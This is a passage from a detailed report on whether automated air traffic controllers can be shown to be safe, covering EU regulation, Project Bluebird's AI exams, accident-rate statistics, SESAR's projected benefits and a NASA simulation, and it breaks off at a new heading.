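A display can show the whole solution space, the set of actions that keep an aircraft safe, instead of proposing one answer. One way to calculate it starts with a circle of 5 miles around another aircraft. Certain combinations of speed and heading would take the controller's aircraft into that circle as both aircraft move. On a diagram of speeds and headings, these combinations form a triangle. The computer draws a triangle for each nearby aircraft, and any point outside all the triangles is safe if the controller's aircraft can fly at that speed. Maastricht's LORD display builds on this idea.

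Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) write in *Solution space path planning* that such displays support controllers well but do not necessarily lead them to the most efficient solution. Existing displays also tend to cover only simple manoeuvres, such as a detour with one turning point. Zou and colleagues therefore developed a program that uses solution spaces to find longer routes.

The program divides the airspace into a grid and marks every point that the aircraft can reach without a conflict. It leaves out points that would require a sharp turn, a very short leg or too long a delay. For each remaining point, it adds the flying time so far to the time of a direct flight from there to the exit. It continues from the point with the lowest total and repeats these steps until it reaches the exit. An engineer or controller can follow the search and see which constraints ruled out the alternatives, which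 is much harder with a neural network.

Zou and colleagues tested the program on random traffic in a Dutch sector, with 20 aircraft at the same level. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a conflict-free route for 98.95% of them. When only one turning point was allowed, it succeeded for 91.25%. A controller could use a program this fast to try out an idea and see the consequences immediately.

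The remaining 1.05% is about one aircraft without a route for every five such traffic situations. The traffic was deliberately extreme, and a real controller could also move aircraft to other flight levels, which is not an option in the program. But the program assumes constant speeds and perfect forecasts, which make the task easier. Zou and colleagues propose wider separation to allow for errors and have not yet tested the program with controllers.

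A solution-space display suits a limit by function because controllers can choose their own solution without having to work out which ones are safe. It might also help with a limit by flight if it marked the headings that would force one of the machine's aircraft to move. Controllers could then prevent some mixed conflicts.

### A high acceptance rate can hide unsafe decisions

These experiments do not show that controllers make safer decisions when they accept more advice. MUFASA's solutions were all workable, and in the follow-up the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict. Accepting 19 of 20 solutions was therefore reasonable. But two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and the experiment could not show whether they would have stopped a dangerous solution.

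If a machine proposes 1,000 solutions, of which 10 are unsafe, a controller who accepts 90% of the safe and unsafe solutions alike lets nine unsafe ones through. A second controller, who accepts 80% of the safe solutions and only one of the unsafe ones, has a lower overall acceptance rate of 79%. Rejecting a safe solution takes time and may reduce efficiency, but it endangers nobody unless the replacement is worse.

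In an early MUFASA trial, described by Borst, Westin and Hilburn in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, three retired controllers and two students used a solution-space display. The controllers repeatedly steered aircraft into areas marked red and lost separation in half of their scenarios, while the students never lost it. The comparison was unfair, because the controllers had a lower-resolution screen and the students already knew the display. Still, one controller defended steering into the red areas by saying that judging the distances on the screen was enough, which suggests that showing safe options helps little if the controller does not believe the display.

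Westin warns that advice in a controller's own style can win trust regardless of how reliable the system is. Such advice may also copy the controller's mistakes, which that controller would find hard to notice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest introducing a tool with familiar solutions and gradually moving towards better ones as trust grows. That could help controllers accept a good tool, but the provider would have to check at each step that they still reject bad advice.

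When autonomy is limited to certain flights, controllers' acceptance is even weaker evidence of safety, because they may be happy to delegate an overflight and never see the turn that puts it in danger.

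## Can the safety of an automated controller be shown before it is used?

Controllers may accept an unsafe machine, so a provider needs evidence beyond their acceptance before it lets software instruct aircraft. How much evidence it needs depends on whether it must show that traffic will be safer than today or just no less safe. Supporters of automation often promise that safety will improve, while the law mostly requires that it not get worse.

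### No less safe, or safer?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) has governed changes to air traffic services since January 2020. For each change, the provider sets safety criteria, and a new system that meets them can be expected to be as safe as the old one. However, a provider may offset a temporary loss of safety with a later improvement, or justify a permanent loss by other benefits, as long as the risk does not become unacceptable.

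According to STAC (2020), the technical service of French civil aviation, some commenters objected that this standard, "as safe as before", did not fit with criteria meant to show that a provider meets an overall safety target. A sector with a poor record could indeed pass a comparison with its own past without improving. EASA's response to the consultation, *CRD to NPA 2014-13*, lists the criteria for safety assessments among the most contentious issues.

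The stricter demand appears in SESAR's research calls. CORDIS's 2023 call *ATM application-oriented research for Artificial Intelligence (AI) for aviation* invites projects on software that follows the traffic situation to "validate benefits in terms of safety". One possible benefit is an extra safety net that takes over tedious monitoring. However, the call lists this validation as just one of several things researchers may do. IFATCA demands more, accepting extra workload only if it brings a tangible gain in safety.

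In the same call, the programme asks for methods to quantify how higher automation affects safety. Earlier work had covered levels 2 and 3 in en-route airspace, and the call extends it to levels 4 and 5 of SESAR's old scale. The programme also asks how to ensure safety "even if not all situations and variations of parameters can be anticipated". CORDIS's *Legal and Regulatory Challenges of Higher Levels of Automation*, a call written before EASA published its first AI roadmap, contains the same request in almost the same words, so the programme evidently still considered the problem open several years later.

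The weaker demand is reasonable in principle, because a machine exactly as safe as people would be worth having if it also reduced delays. But nobody can know the machine's risk exactly before using it. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a provider that wants to be confident of no loss of safety needs a machine that looks about twice as safe as people. When the evidence is thin, the weaker demand is therefore almost as hard to meet as the stricter one.

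### How a provider assesses a change

The air traffic service provider has to identify the hazards itself, although manufacturers can supply evidence about their products. For an automated controller at SESAR level 3, the provider would first describe everything the change affects, including staff, procedures and neighbouring sectors. It would then list hazards, such as a wrong turn or a failure in a full sector, and estimate how often each could occur and how severe the consequences could be. If the estimated risk is too high, the provider can refine the analysis, add protection or abandon the change.

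Many of these risks are too hard to calculate, so EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) allows proxies, which are quantities that stand in for risk. A proxy must have a justified causal link to harm, and the provider must be able to measure it and treat it independently of other proxies. EASA's example is a control tower that replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones. Nobody can say how many accidents this would cause or prevent, but the provider can use cameras and eye trackers to measure how long controllers look down instead of out of the window. It can also count wrong departure routes, and might require the share of these errors to fall by more than 20%.

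A provider cannot add a proxy to a calculated risk. In another of EASA's examples, a wind farm near an airport interferes with radar and causes flicker that distracts controllers. The provider can calculate the radar risk but has only a proxy for the flicker, so it has to argue subjectively that an improvement in one makes up for a deterioration in the other. An automated controller would raise the same difficulty if it missed fewer conflicts but made takeovers slower.

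For software, the provider also needs evidence that the program does what its requirements specify. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) suggests software assurance levels, which link the rigour of this evidence to the worst credible effect of a malfunction and its likelihood. At stricter levels, someone other than the developer has to do certain checks. If two components can fail together, both get the level of the more critical one. A less critical display could therefore need the same level as the program that sends turn instructions to aircraft, unless the designers prevent the two from failing together.

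An assurance level describes how carefully people specified, built and checked the software, not how often it will fail. "Show the aircraft where the radar finds it" is a fairly complete requirement for a radar display, but for an automated controller someone would have to write down what a good decision is in every kind of traffic. If that specification were incomplete, a program could follow it perfectly and still make bad decisions. EASA requires the specification to be correct and complete, but achieving this is much of the difficulty. The CAA, the British regulator, also says in its guide for assessors that it is impractical to carry out every possible check on the whole of a change, so assessors have to choose which parts of the safety case to examine.

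### SESAR's barriers and maturity gates

SESAR projects assess safety earlier, while a concept is still under development. They begin with pre-existing hazards, the dangers that air traffic management exists to remove, such as two flights whose planned paths cross. In SESAR JU reports, analysts then set the safety criteria by asking how much the new concept reduces these dangers when it works and what new ones it creates when it fails.

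The main tool is a set of accident-incident models. *Risk Framework*, a SESAR project's review of risk models, illustrates them with a model of mid-air collision. It represents the system as a series of barriers, such as planning, the controller's instructions, the conflict alert and TCAS. An accident happens only if a conflict gets through all of them.

A made-up example shows why the barriers need to be assessed together. Out of a million conflicts, controllers fail to resolve 100 before the conflict alert. They resolve 90 of these after the alert, and TCAS resolves nine of the remaining ten, which leaves one collision. Suppose a machine replaces the controllers in the first step and misses only 50 conflicts. If controllers who have not followed the traffic resolve only 35 of these after the alert, TCAS has to deal with 15. At the same success rate, it leaves an average of 1.5 collisions,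 so the whole system is less safe even though the machine misses half as many conflicts as the controllers did.

As a concept develops, it passes through maturity gates based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where only basic principles have been established, to 9, where a system has been proven in operation. SESAR 3 JU, the current Joint Undertaking, describes validation as part of this development cycle. The safety analysis becomes more detailed at each stage, an approach already covered in the good-practice guidance of CAATS II (2012), an earlier European project. This should allow researchers to drop a dangerous idea before anyone has spent much money on it. Passing a gate does not authorise use of the system, and a provider must still assess it for its own airspace.

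### Thirteen years without an accident

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, limited air traffic management's direct contribution to a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without an error or failure in the service. Providers now set their own criteria under the EU regulation, but the figure is still a useful benchmark.

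ESARR 4 also gives the ceiling as 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which implies an average flight of about an hour and a half. At that length, the 10.1 million flights of 2023 come to about 15 million flight hours. The ceiling would allow about one accident every four years across Europe.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show with this confidence that the rate is below the ceiling of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, the machine would have to control traffic for 3 ÷ (1.55 × 10⁻⁸), or about 193 million, flight hours without causing an accident.

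The table shows how long this would take if the machine controlled all European traffic, or a single sector that always holds 15 aircraft.

| What the test has to show | Flight hours needed | All European traffic | One sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate below the ceiling, with no accident during the test | 193 million | 13 years | 1,470 years |
| The same, with one accident during the test | 306 million | 20 years | 2,330 years |
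| Rate below a tenth of the ceiling, with no accident | 1.9 billion | 130 years | 14,700 years |
| Serious incidents below 1,000 times the ceiling, with none during the test | 193,000 | 5 days | 18 months |

The third row matters because the ceiling covers every kind of accident the service contributes to, including collisions on the ground. EUROCONTROL notes that the ceiling applies to the whole system and may have to be divided among its parts. An automated en-route controller would be allotted only a share of it.

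The software would also have to behave the same way throughout these hours. EASA expects assurance evidence to come from a known version of a program. An update that changes how the machine resolves conflicts would weaken the earlier record, and a control centre is unlikely to go 13 years without changing its software.

The last row looks much more practical. A serious incident might be a loss of more than half the required separation with neither the crew nor the controller fully in control. ESARR 4 left the ceiling for such incidents blank until there was enough data, but some European providers have assumed that they are tolerable a thousand times as often as accidents. At that rate, live traffic could produce useful evidence within months or years. But this evidence only supports conclusions about accidents if a machine's incidents turn into accidents as often as people's do. That is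 doubtful, because a controller who makes a mistake is usually watching the traffic and may correct it, while nobody may be watching a machine at SESAR level 4.

### What the record of people and safety nets can show

Even the safety of today's system is hard to measure. From 2003 to 2023, no two airliners collided in flight under European control. At roughly 9 million flights a year, that is about 280 million flight hours, which puts the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But this period starts just after the Überlingen collision, which biases the estimate downward. Including 2002 gives one collision in about 295 million hours and raises the bound to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The true rate may be far lower than either figure, but collision data alone are too sparse to establish how much lower.

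Targets based on accident data are uncertain too. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method linked to EUROCONTROL's safety guidance, gives an illustrative target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for 2015. This is about 60% above the ESARR 4 ceiling, although the draft notes that the two figures have the same order of magnitude. A machine with a rate between them would meet the draft's target but exceed the ESARR 4 ceiling.

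Incidents are more common than accidents, but comparing them still takes time. If people had 100 serious incidents and a machine had 80 in the same amount of traffic, the difference would be weak evidence that the machine was safer. If incidents occur independently, chance alone typically produces differences of about 13 between two such counts. The counts also depend on how reliably people report incidents, so a machine that logs everything may look worse than staff who miss or forget some.

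Nobody can count the collisions that TCAS has prevented either, because aircraft that pass safely after a crew follows an advisory might have missed each other anyway. Analysts therefore simulate many encounters with and without TCAS, and divide the collision risk with it by the risk without it to get a risk ratio. In these simulations, TCAS removes most of the risk that remains after air traffic control has failed, but the result depends heavily on whether pilots follow the advisories. For example, if TCAS removed 90% of the risk when pilots complied and none when they did not, full compliance would leave 10% of the risk, while 70% compliance would leave 37%. The Überlingen collision showed that the risk can be even higher when only one of the two crews complies than when neither does.

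The effect of conflict alerts is also hard to isolate, because alerts came into use alongside better radar, training and procedures. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiments, the effect of a similar tool depended on its accuracy.

The conflict alert and TCAS have long records in daily use, but those records are only weak evidence for the safety of an automated controller. Both tools were added as a backup to people who were already separating the traffic. If either tool fails to give a warning, the controller's own work still protects the aircraft. An automated controller would replace that work, so its failures would remove a protection that exists today.

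### Simulation and proof

A hundred computers could simulate 193 million flight hours in less than six days. Each would run a sector with 15 aircraft a thousand times faster than real time, and so simulate 15,000 flight hours every hour. They could also concentrate on storms, radio failures and other rare events that would take years to occur in one sector.

The result depends on how accurately the simulation represents real traffic. If simulated pilots always turn within ten seconds, no number of runs will show what happens when one takes a minute. The bound of 3/*n* would then apply only to simulated traffic.

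Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of British en-route airspace to test AI controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how the twin combines historical and live operational data with a model of aircraft performance. Aircraft can follow recorded paths or paths the model generates. The model is probabilistic, so the same climb instruction can produce different climbs, and an AI controller has to work without knowing exactly what an aircraft will do.

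A formal proof shows mathematically that a program can never do certain things, as long as stated assumptions hold. For example, one might prove that an automated controller never sends a turn instruction that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other. EASA's list of industrial standards includes a supplement on formal methods, so the rules already provide for this kind of evidence.

Such a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test, but real conditions may not meet those assumptions. If a proof allows for speed errors of up to 22 knots, a forecast gap of 8 miles will still be more than 5 miles after eight minutes. An error of 30 knots could reduce it to 4 miles, and the aircraft would lose separation even though the proof was valid. Vertical separation is easier to prove because a proof that two aircraft stay at different levels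 need not include the wind. The most valuable proofs may therefore be about simple limits on what the machine may send, with a separate program enforcing them.

### Project Bluebird puts machines through the trainees' exam

New controllers at NATS start with a five-month basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for machines over a year, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. British regulations set objectives that the course must cover, 39 of which are suitable for practical assessment. The machines can practise on about 30 exercises but do not see the final exams beforehand.

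Human trainees have to show competence in six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. The project assesses machines in only the first four, and coordination only partly, because the conditions for handing flights to the next sector are fixed in advance. Since communication is not assessed, a machine sends instructions through software and does not have to understand a pilot on the radio. The exam is therefore easier than the one trainees take, which is only an early step towards a licence.

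Each machine took three 30-minute exams. An instructor watched each exam, graded every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" and explained the grades in a report. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and decided whether each area was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, so an isolated mistake need not matter, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

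Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors judge consistently by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by machines. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in a whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both values were far above those from randomly shuffled grades, and the instructors were about as consistent on machines as on people. This is decent agreement for such a complicated skill, but the grades still depend enough on personal judgement that no one should decide whether a machine is safe from one instructor's grade alone.

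The project tested two programs. Hawk follows rules taken from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' feedback. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the paths to find safe and efficient ones. The project gave both programs the exams in January 2025 and retested Hawk in August.

| Program and date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
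|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk's progress shows that detailed criticism can help. In January, Hawk failed three times to get aircraft to the levels agreed with the next sector. The developers changed its priorities, and in August every aircraft reached its level. They also made it look for conflicts earlier and put aircraft in position sooner, which earned it a satisfactory grade for planning.

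In an interview in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS attributes one program's failure to a lack of processing power. The team had limited how far ahead the program planned so that it could keep up with the exam. This may explain poor planning, but a faster computer would not necessarily make a program safer, because the safety problem was in the kind of plan the machines accepted.

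### Separation kept and separation ensured

Neither program lost separation in the exams where the assessor commented on safety. However, the assessor noted several cases in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, in which Hawk assigned headings too late.

A climbing aircraft illustrates the difference. One airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet while another climbs from 30,000 to 37,000 feet on a converging path. At 2,000 feet a minute, the second aircraft will reach 36,000 feet in three minutes, when the two are still 10 miles apart. They will then stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the plan works.

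If the aircraft climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it needs four minutes. In the extra minute, at a closing speed of 480 knots, the two aircraft come 8 miles closer. They are about 2 miles apart just before the climbing aircraft is 1,000 feet clear of the other, so they have lost separation. A controller who ensures separation stops the climb at 34,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed. That plan works at either climb rate, even if the radio fails.

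A machine whose forecasts are usually right can therefore complete an exam without losing separation and still be unsafe. The instructors' stricter standard reveals this, and it also produces more evidence than counting losses of separation. Three exams last 90 minutes in total. By the rule of 3/*n*, no losses in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour, whereas seven safety faults are enough to show that something is wrong.

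The number of instructions that fail to ensure separation could be a good proxy in EASA's sense, because it has a clear causal link to collisions and instructors can measure it. To use it as a criterion, a provider would also need the same figure for licensed controllers, who sometimes have good reasons to leave a conflict alone. Carvell and colleagues do not report that figure.

A pass would still be weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a trainee. Instructors know from experience how people who pass the basic course usually develop, and that someone who can handle one crossing conflict will probably understand a slightly different one. A program may handle the first conflict perfectly and fail on the second because of a rule that nobody noticed. Machines would therefore need many more exams than people, with small variations between exams, which are easy to arrange in a simulator.

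The exams also depend on how well the twin reproduces the college's simulator. Carvell and colleagues replayed instructions from 46 trainee runs and compared the aircraft's paths. The average error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles sideways and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. In the least accurate of the three exams, 92.1% of aircraft stayed within limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This accuracy is good enough to reproduce the exam, but the test compares one simulator with another, so it does not show that either behaves like real traffic.

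### A program that tests its own instructions

Bluebird's researchers have since designed Mallard, a program that tries to ensure separation directly. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard simulates each plan before sending an instruction. It looks up to an hour ahead and varies the wind and the pilots' response times. It also checks what would happen if aircraft received no further instructions for 15 minutes. If a plan fails, Mallard tries another strategy from a list based on controllers' methods and simulates all the traffic again, in case the solution has created a new conflict.

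Mallard simplifies the task by keeping aircraft on fixed routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side. Aircraft in the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart, so they are separated even at the same level. An aircraft on the centreline is only half that distance from either lane, so it still needs vertical separation from traffic there. Mallard has far fewer choices under this layout than a controller who can turn an aircraft in any direction, but the layout works only in suitable airspace.

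So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers who reviewed its decisions found they resembled expert reasoning. Kent and colleagues have not yet reported exam results for it. Its checks are weaker than a proof because they cover only a sample of possible winds and delays. If the same digital twin is used to choose the instructions and to grade them, a mistake in the twin could make a dangerous plan look safe both times. An independent simulator or real traffic data would be a better test.

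### Shadow running

In shadow running, a program receives live traffic data and makes decisions, but none of its decisions are sent to aircraft. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe Bluebird's plan for such a trial in 2026. Data would flow one way, out of the control centre at Swanwick, and the program would instruct digital copies of the aircraft. The researchers would then compare the program's performance with that of the controllers on duty.

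In an earlier rehearsal with recorded traffic, the program controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above and commented on its work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising". The controllers also pointed out where the digital twin was unrealistic. For example, some aircraft entered at places where real aircraft would not have.

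Shadow running is good at revealing problems with real data, such as missing flight plans, late route changes or weather that nobody put into the simulation. It is less good at showing how the program's decisions would turn out. If the program turns an aircraft left but the controller lets it fly straight on, the program's version of the flight from then on exists only in the twin. After twenty minutes and a few such differences, the live trial has largely become a simulation that started from real traffic.

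The researchers could restart the simulated traffic from the real positions every few minutes, which would keep it realistic but hide the later consequences of a bad plan. Comparing short and long runs would be more informative than using either alone.

In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still described the live trial of a sector as an aim and called it the first of its kind in the world. The project does not appear to have published results from the trial since. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). This shows that the technology is useful, but provides little evidence about whether a machine could control traffic safely. According to the Turing Institute, an autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate and bring into operation, so the project plans to turn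 to more modest uses after the trial.

### Letting the machine start small

A provider can also collect evidence in operation, once it has enough to begin safely. It might first let the machine propose solutions that a controller must approve, then let it control a few level flights at quiet times, and only later add climbing aircraft or busier hours. ESARR 4 requires providers to verify safety before a change, during the transition and throughout operation.

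Each stage provides a different kind of evidence. While controllers must approve every solution the machine proposes, a year without incidents shows that the controllers and the machine are safe together, but not what the machine would have done alone. Incident statistics miss the solutions that controllers corrected before they caused trouble, so the provider has to record every proposal that a controller rejected or changed and simulate what would have happened if it had been carried out unchanged.

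Once the machine acts alone, evidence of its safety accumulates slowly. After 10,000 flight hours without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is 3 per 10,000 hours, about 19 times the rate in the last row of the table above. Lowering the bound to that rate would take about 193,000 hours without a serious incident. The provider could reach that total by combining data from several centres, but only if their traffic and software were similar enough. Hours of level flight on quiet nights are also weak evidence that the machine can safely handle climbs through a busy sector.

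EASA wants the safety case to specify beforehand what the provider will monitor, so that the provider can tell whether the assumptions in it still hold. Where several backups make a complete failure very rare, EASA suggests monitoring the individual parts, which fail more often. A provider could likewise track how often the machine's climb forecasts are wrong, how often it changes its plan and how often a separate monitor blocks an instruction, and set a limit for each before the first flight. For example, if the forecasts were wrong twice as often as the safety case assumed, the machine would go back to only making proposals until engineers had found out why.

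## Do the promised gains require less human control?

Collecting this evidence will take years, so it matters how much Europe would lose if controllers kept approving every decision. In the 2025 Master Plan, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects modernisation to make room for about 16 million flights a year by 2050, save up to 400 million tonnes of CO2 and return EUR 17 for every euro invested. By its figures, just over half of the operational benefits come from projects that leave the decisions with controllers. It expects the rest from the final phase, which starts in 2035, but does not calculate how much of this remainder requires machines to act without approval.

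### How the Joint Undertaking calculates the gains

The network could have handled 8.5 million flights in 2023 with half a minute of delay per flight. The Joint Undertaking expects the tools planned up to 2035 to raise this capacity by 60%, to 13.6 million. The final phase would bring it to between 17 and 20.4 million.

The estimate for the tools up to 2035 rests on a simulation by EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flows across the European network, according to a companion document from the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The simulation compares two versions of the year 2040, one with only the improvements already planned and one with a selection of SESAR tools. It derives each sector's capacity from the controller's workload, so a tool that saves the controller time on each flight makes room for more flights. Controllers therefore still do the work in the model. Its assumptions are favourable,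 since 90% of aircraft have a data link and military activity never closes airspace.

The traffic forecast in the same document implies about 13.7 million flights in 2040. If the simulation is right, Europe could handle the expected traffic until about 2040 with controllers approving every solution. The 16 million flights forecast for 2050 would exceed that capacity by 18%. But the Joint Undertaking also forecasts faster growth of 5% a year. At that rate, traffic would reach 13.6 million flights around 2029, before most of the tools are in place.

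To calculate the gains from the final phase, experts estimated how much delay, fuel and money air traffic management wasted in 2023, set targets for 2050 and subtracted what the earlier tools should achieve. They attributed the rest to the final phase. Its figures therefore describe what Europe would like to gain and include no estimate of how well an automated controller would perform.

The CO2 figure depends heavily on this method. An average flight burned 6,400 kilograms of fuel in 2023, and EUROCONTROL's reviewers attributed 9.3% of that to inefficiencies in air traffic management. The Joint Undertaking expects to save 1.6% with the tools up to 2035 and the other 7.7% in the final phase. That would eliminate the inefficiency entirely, which the Joint Undertaking acknowledges is more than the reviewers considered possible. Neither a controller nor a machine can remove all of it, because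 two aircraft cannot use the same level at the same crossing point at the same time.

Adding up the yearly savings gives 432 million tonnes of CO2 by 2050, or 215 million without the final phase. The second figure looks too high, because the Joint Undertaking puts total emissions from 2023 to 2050 at 7,792 million tonnes before SESAR's savings, and 1.6% of that is only 125 million. By these figures, the final phase accounts for about 70% of the saving rather than half. The comparison of 400 million tonnes with almost three years of European aviation emissions also overstates the saving. Emissions in 2023 were 261 million tonnes when fuel production is included, as it is in the saving, so the saving equals about a year and a half of emissions.

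The return of EUR 17 per euro invested comes from dividing EUR 427 billion of benefits by EUR 25.5 billion of investment. The benefits include EUR 109 billion from additional flights, without which the return would be about EUR 12. The investment figure excludes research and running costs. The Joint Undertaking also treats a euro in 2050 as equal to a euro today, although nearly two-thirds of the benefits arrive after 2040. At a discount rate of 4%, EUR 100 in 2050 is worth about EUR 38 in 2025. Discounting would lower the return considerably, but probably not enough to make the programme a bad investment.

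### What comes before the final phase

The Joint Undertaking divides the remaining EUR 318 billion by type of benefit and by phase. Common Project 1 is the package of solutions that EU law already requires.

| Benefit by 2050, in EUR billion | Common Project 1 | Tools up to 2035 | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace capacity | 23.5 | 54 | 13 |
| Airport capacity | 2 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fuel and CO2 | 10 | 14 | 63 |
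| Passengers' time | Counted under capacity | 14 | 66.5 |
| Cost of air navigation services | 6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| Total | 41 | 126 | 151 |

About 85% of both the capacity gains and the staff-cost savings come from the earlier phases, although machines would relieve controllers most in the final phase. This is partly because the earlier tools have more years to produce benefits before 2050.

The largest gain promised for the final phase is time saved for passengers. The average flight departed 18 minutes late in 2023, and this phase is supposed to cut the delay by 6 to 8 minutes. Much of the improvement would come from fewer knock-on delays, which occur when an aircraft or its crew arrives late from the previous flight. The Joint Undertaking expects airlines, airports and control centres to reduce these by sharing data and coordinating better. That requires more automation in planning and enough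 airspace capacity, but not necessarily a machine that separates aircraft by itself.

Only the last item depends explicitly on controllers' productivity. The Joint Undertaking assumes that higher automation will let each controller handle more flights, and that this will save more than the technology costs. The value of taking controllers out of individual decisions is therefore between EUR 6.5 billion and EUR 151 billion, or 2% to 47% of the operational benefits, which is too wide a range to settle the argument for level 4.

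The sensitivity analysis does not narrow it. The Joint Undertaking starts from a net benefit of EUR 293 billion and changes one assumption at a time:

- A five-year delay to the final phase costs EUR 36 billion, while finishing five years early adds EUR 67 billion.
- Halving the time that passengers save in the final phase costs EUR 34 billion.
- Halving the fuel price costs EUR 25 billion.
- No traffic growth after 2040 costs EUR 18 billion.
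- A fuel saving 20% smaller than planned in the final phase costs EUR 12 billion.
- A cost overrun of 20% costs EUR 2 billion.

Even if all six went wrong and the losses simply added up, EUR 166 billion would remain. The Joint Undertaking does not test the most relevant case here, in which the final phase never arrives because nobody can show that the machines are safe. Removing that phase's benefits and its EUR 9.2 billion of investment leaves about EUR 150 billion. So by the programme's own figures, modernisation would be well worth the money even if controllers kept every decision.

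### The German argument against more tools

This conclusion depends on support tools working as well as the simulation assumes. Twenty years ago, Bierwagen, Tautz and Poppe, three specialists at the German provider DFS, doubted that they would. Their paper *Automation in Air Traffic Control* put the capacity gain from each tool at 2–4%, when Europe needed at least 30%. If the gains multiplied and never overlapped, reaching 30% would take seven tools at 4% each, or fourteen at 2%.

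They gave two reasons why tools disappoint. A controller has to enter data into each tool and monitor it, which takes up some of the time the tool saves. Most tools also rely on a forecast of each aircraft's path, and the largest source of error in that forecast is the controller's next instruction, which the computer does not have. A more accurate predicted path from the aircraft's own computer does not help if the controller is about to change the aircraft's course.

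The DFS team therefore wanted the machine to plan the instructions as well as the paths. A planning controller would review the plan five to ten minutes ahead, and the executive controller would check each instruction for safety and pass it to the pilot. This would radically change the controllers' work, but it corresponds roughly to SESAR level 2 because a person still approves each instruction. The paper gives good reasons not to add one tool after another, but only weak support for level 4.

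Its evidence is also thin. The team admitted that most of the estimates of 2–4% had not been validated. Its first trial simulated traffic over southern Germany in four sectors with different levels of automation. In the most automated sector, where the machine always found a solution, controllers reported a low workload. But they said they sometimes struggled to keep track of the situation because they could not see how the program reached its decisions. The sectors ran at about 80% of their maximum load, so the trial could not show a capacity gain of 30% or any other size.

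### NASA's sectors with 62 aircraft

NASA tested a much larger increase in traffic. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) reports a simulation of eight high-altitude sectors in the central United States, run on four afternoons in 2010. Twelve active or recently retired controllers and supervisors worked the sectors in one-hour shifts. Each run lasted three hours and contained 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, about twice the normal density on average. One sector, usually limited to 18 aircraft, held 62 at one point.

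The machine looked for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and sent solutions directly to the aircraft by data link. It involved the controller only if a solution would cause too much delay or too large a change of path or level. If a conflict was still unresolved two minutes before separation would be lost, a second program sent an instruction to turn, and the controller then had to put the aircraft back on a route to its destination. Controllers also steered traffic around storms and kept flights into busy airports on schedule. This was closest to SESAR level 3, although nobody could have followed every decision in a sector that full.

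The controllers' workload no longer depended on the number of aircraft. It rose with storms and arrival schedules instead, and some controllers called the work "dull and boring" in quiet periods. The extra distance flown per flight was almost the same in the heavier traffic (0.76 nautical miles) as in the lighter traffic (0.67).

The safety results were much less impressive. The researchers had arranged the traffic so that 1,450 pairs of aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted, and 42 losses occurred. The machine and the controllers therefore prevented about 97%. But with an average of 24 aircraft in each of eight sectors for 12 hours, 42 losses amount to one every 55 flight hours, which no provider could accept. Late or missing conflict detection contributed to 64% of the losses. In 12%, the controller and the machine had issued solutions that interfered with each other. Only nine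 of the 42 involved two aircraft in level flight, which supports Maastricht's choice to begin with level overflights.

Controllers also had to reroute aircraft around the storms by hand, using a planning tool and an imperfect forecast. When storms grew in heavy traffic, aircraft still spent 325 of the expected 664 minutes inside them. Automating separation had allowed so many aircraft into the sector that the work left for people became the bottleneck. Controllers who felt overloaded asked for that work to be automated too, but others wanted to take work back, most often the approval of climbs and descents.

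Prevot and colleagues conclude that automated separation could be effective and acceptable after further refinements. Their study shows that it could remove today's limit on the number of aircraft, but does not show that Europe needs it for 16 million flights. To show that, the researchers would have had to run the same traffic with a machine that proposed solutions and waited for approval. In the study, every aircraft also had a working data link, and the automation never failed as a whole.

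### Would approval slow the system down?

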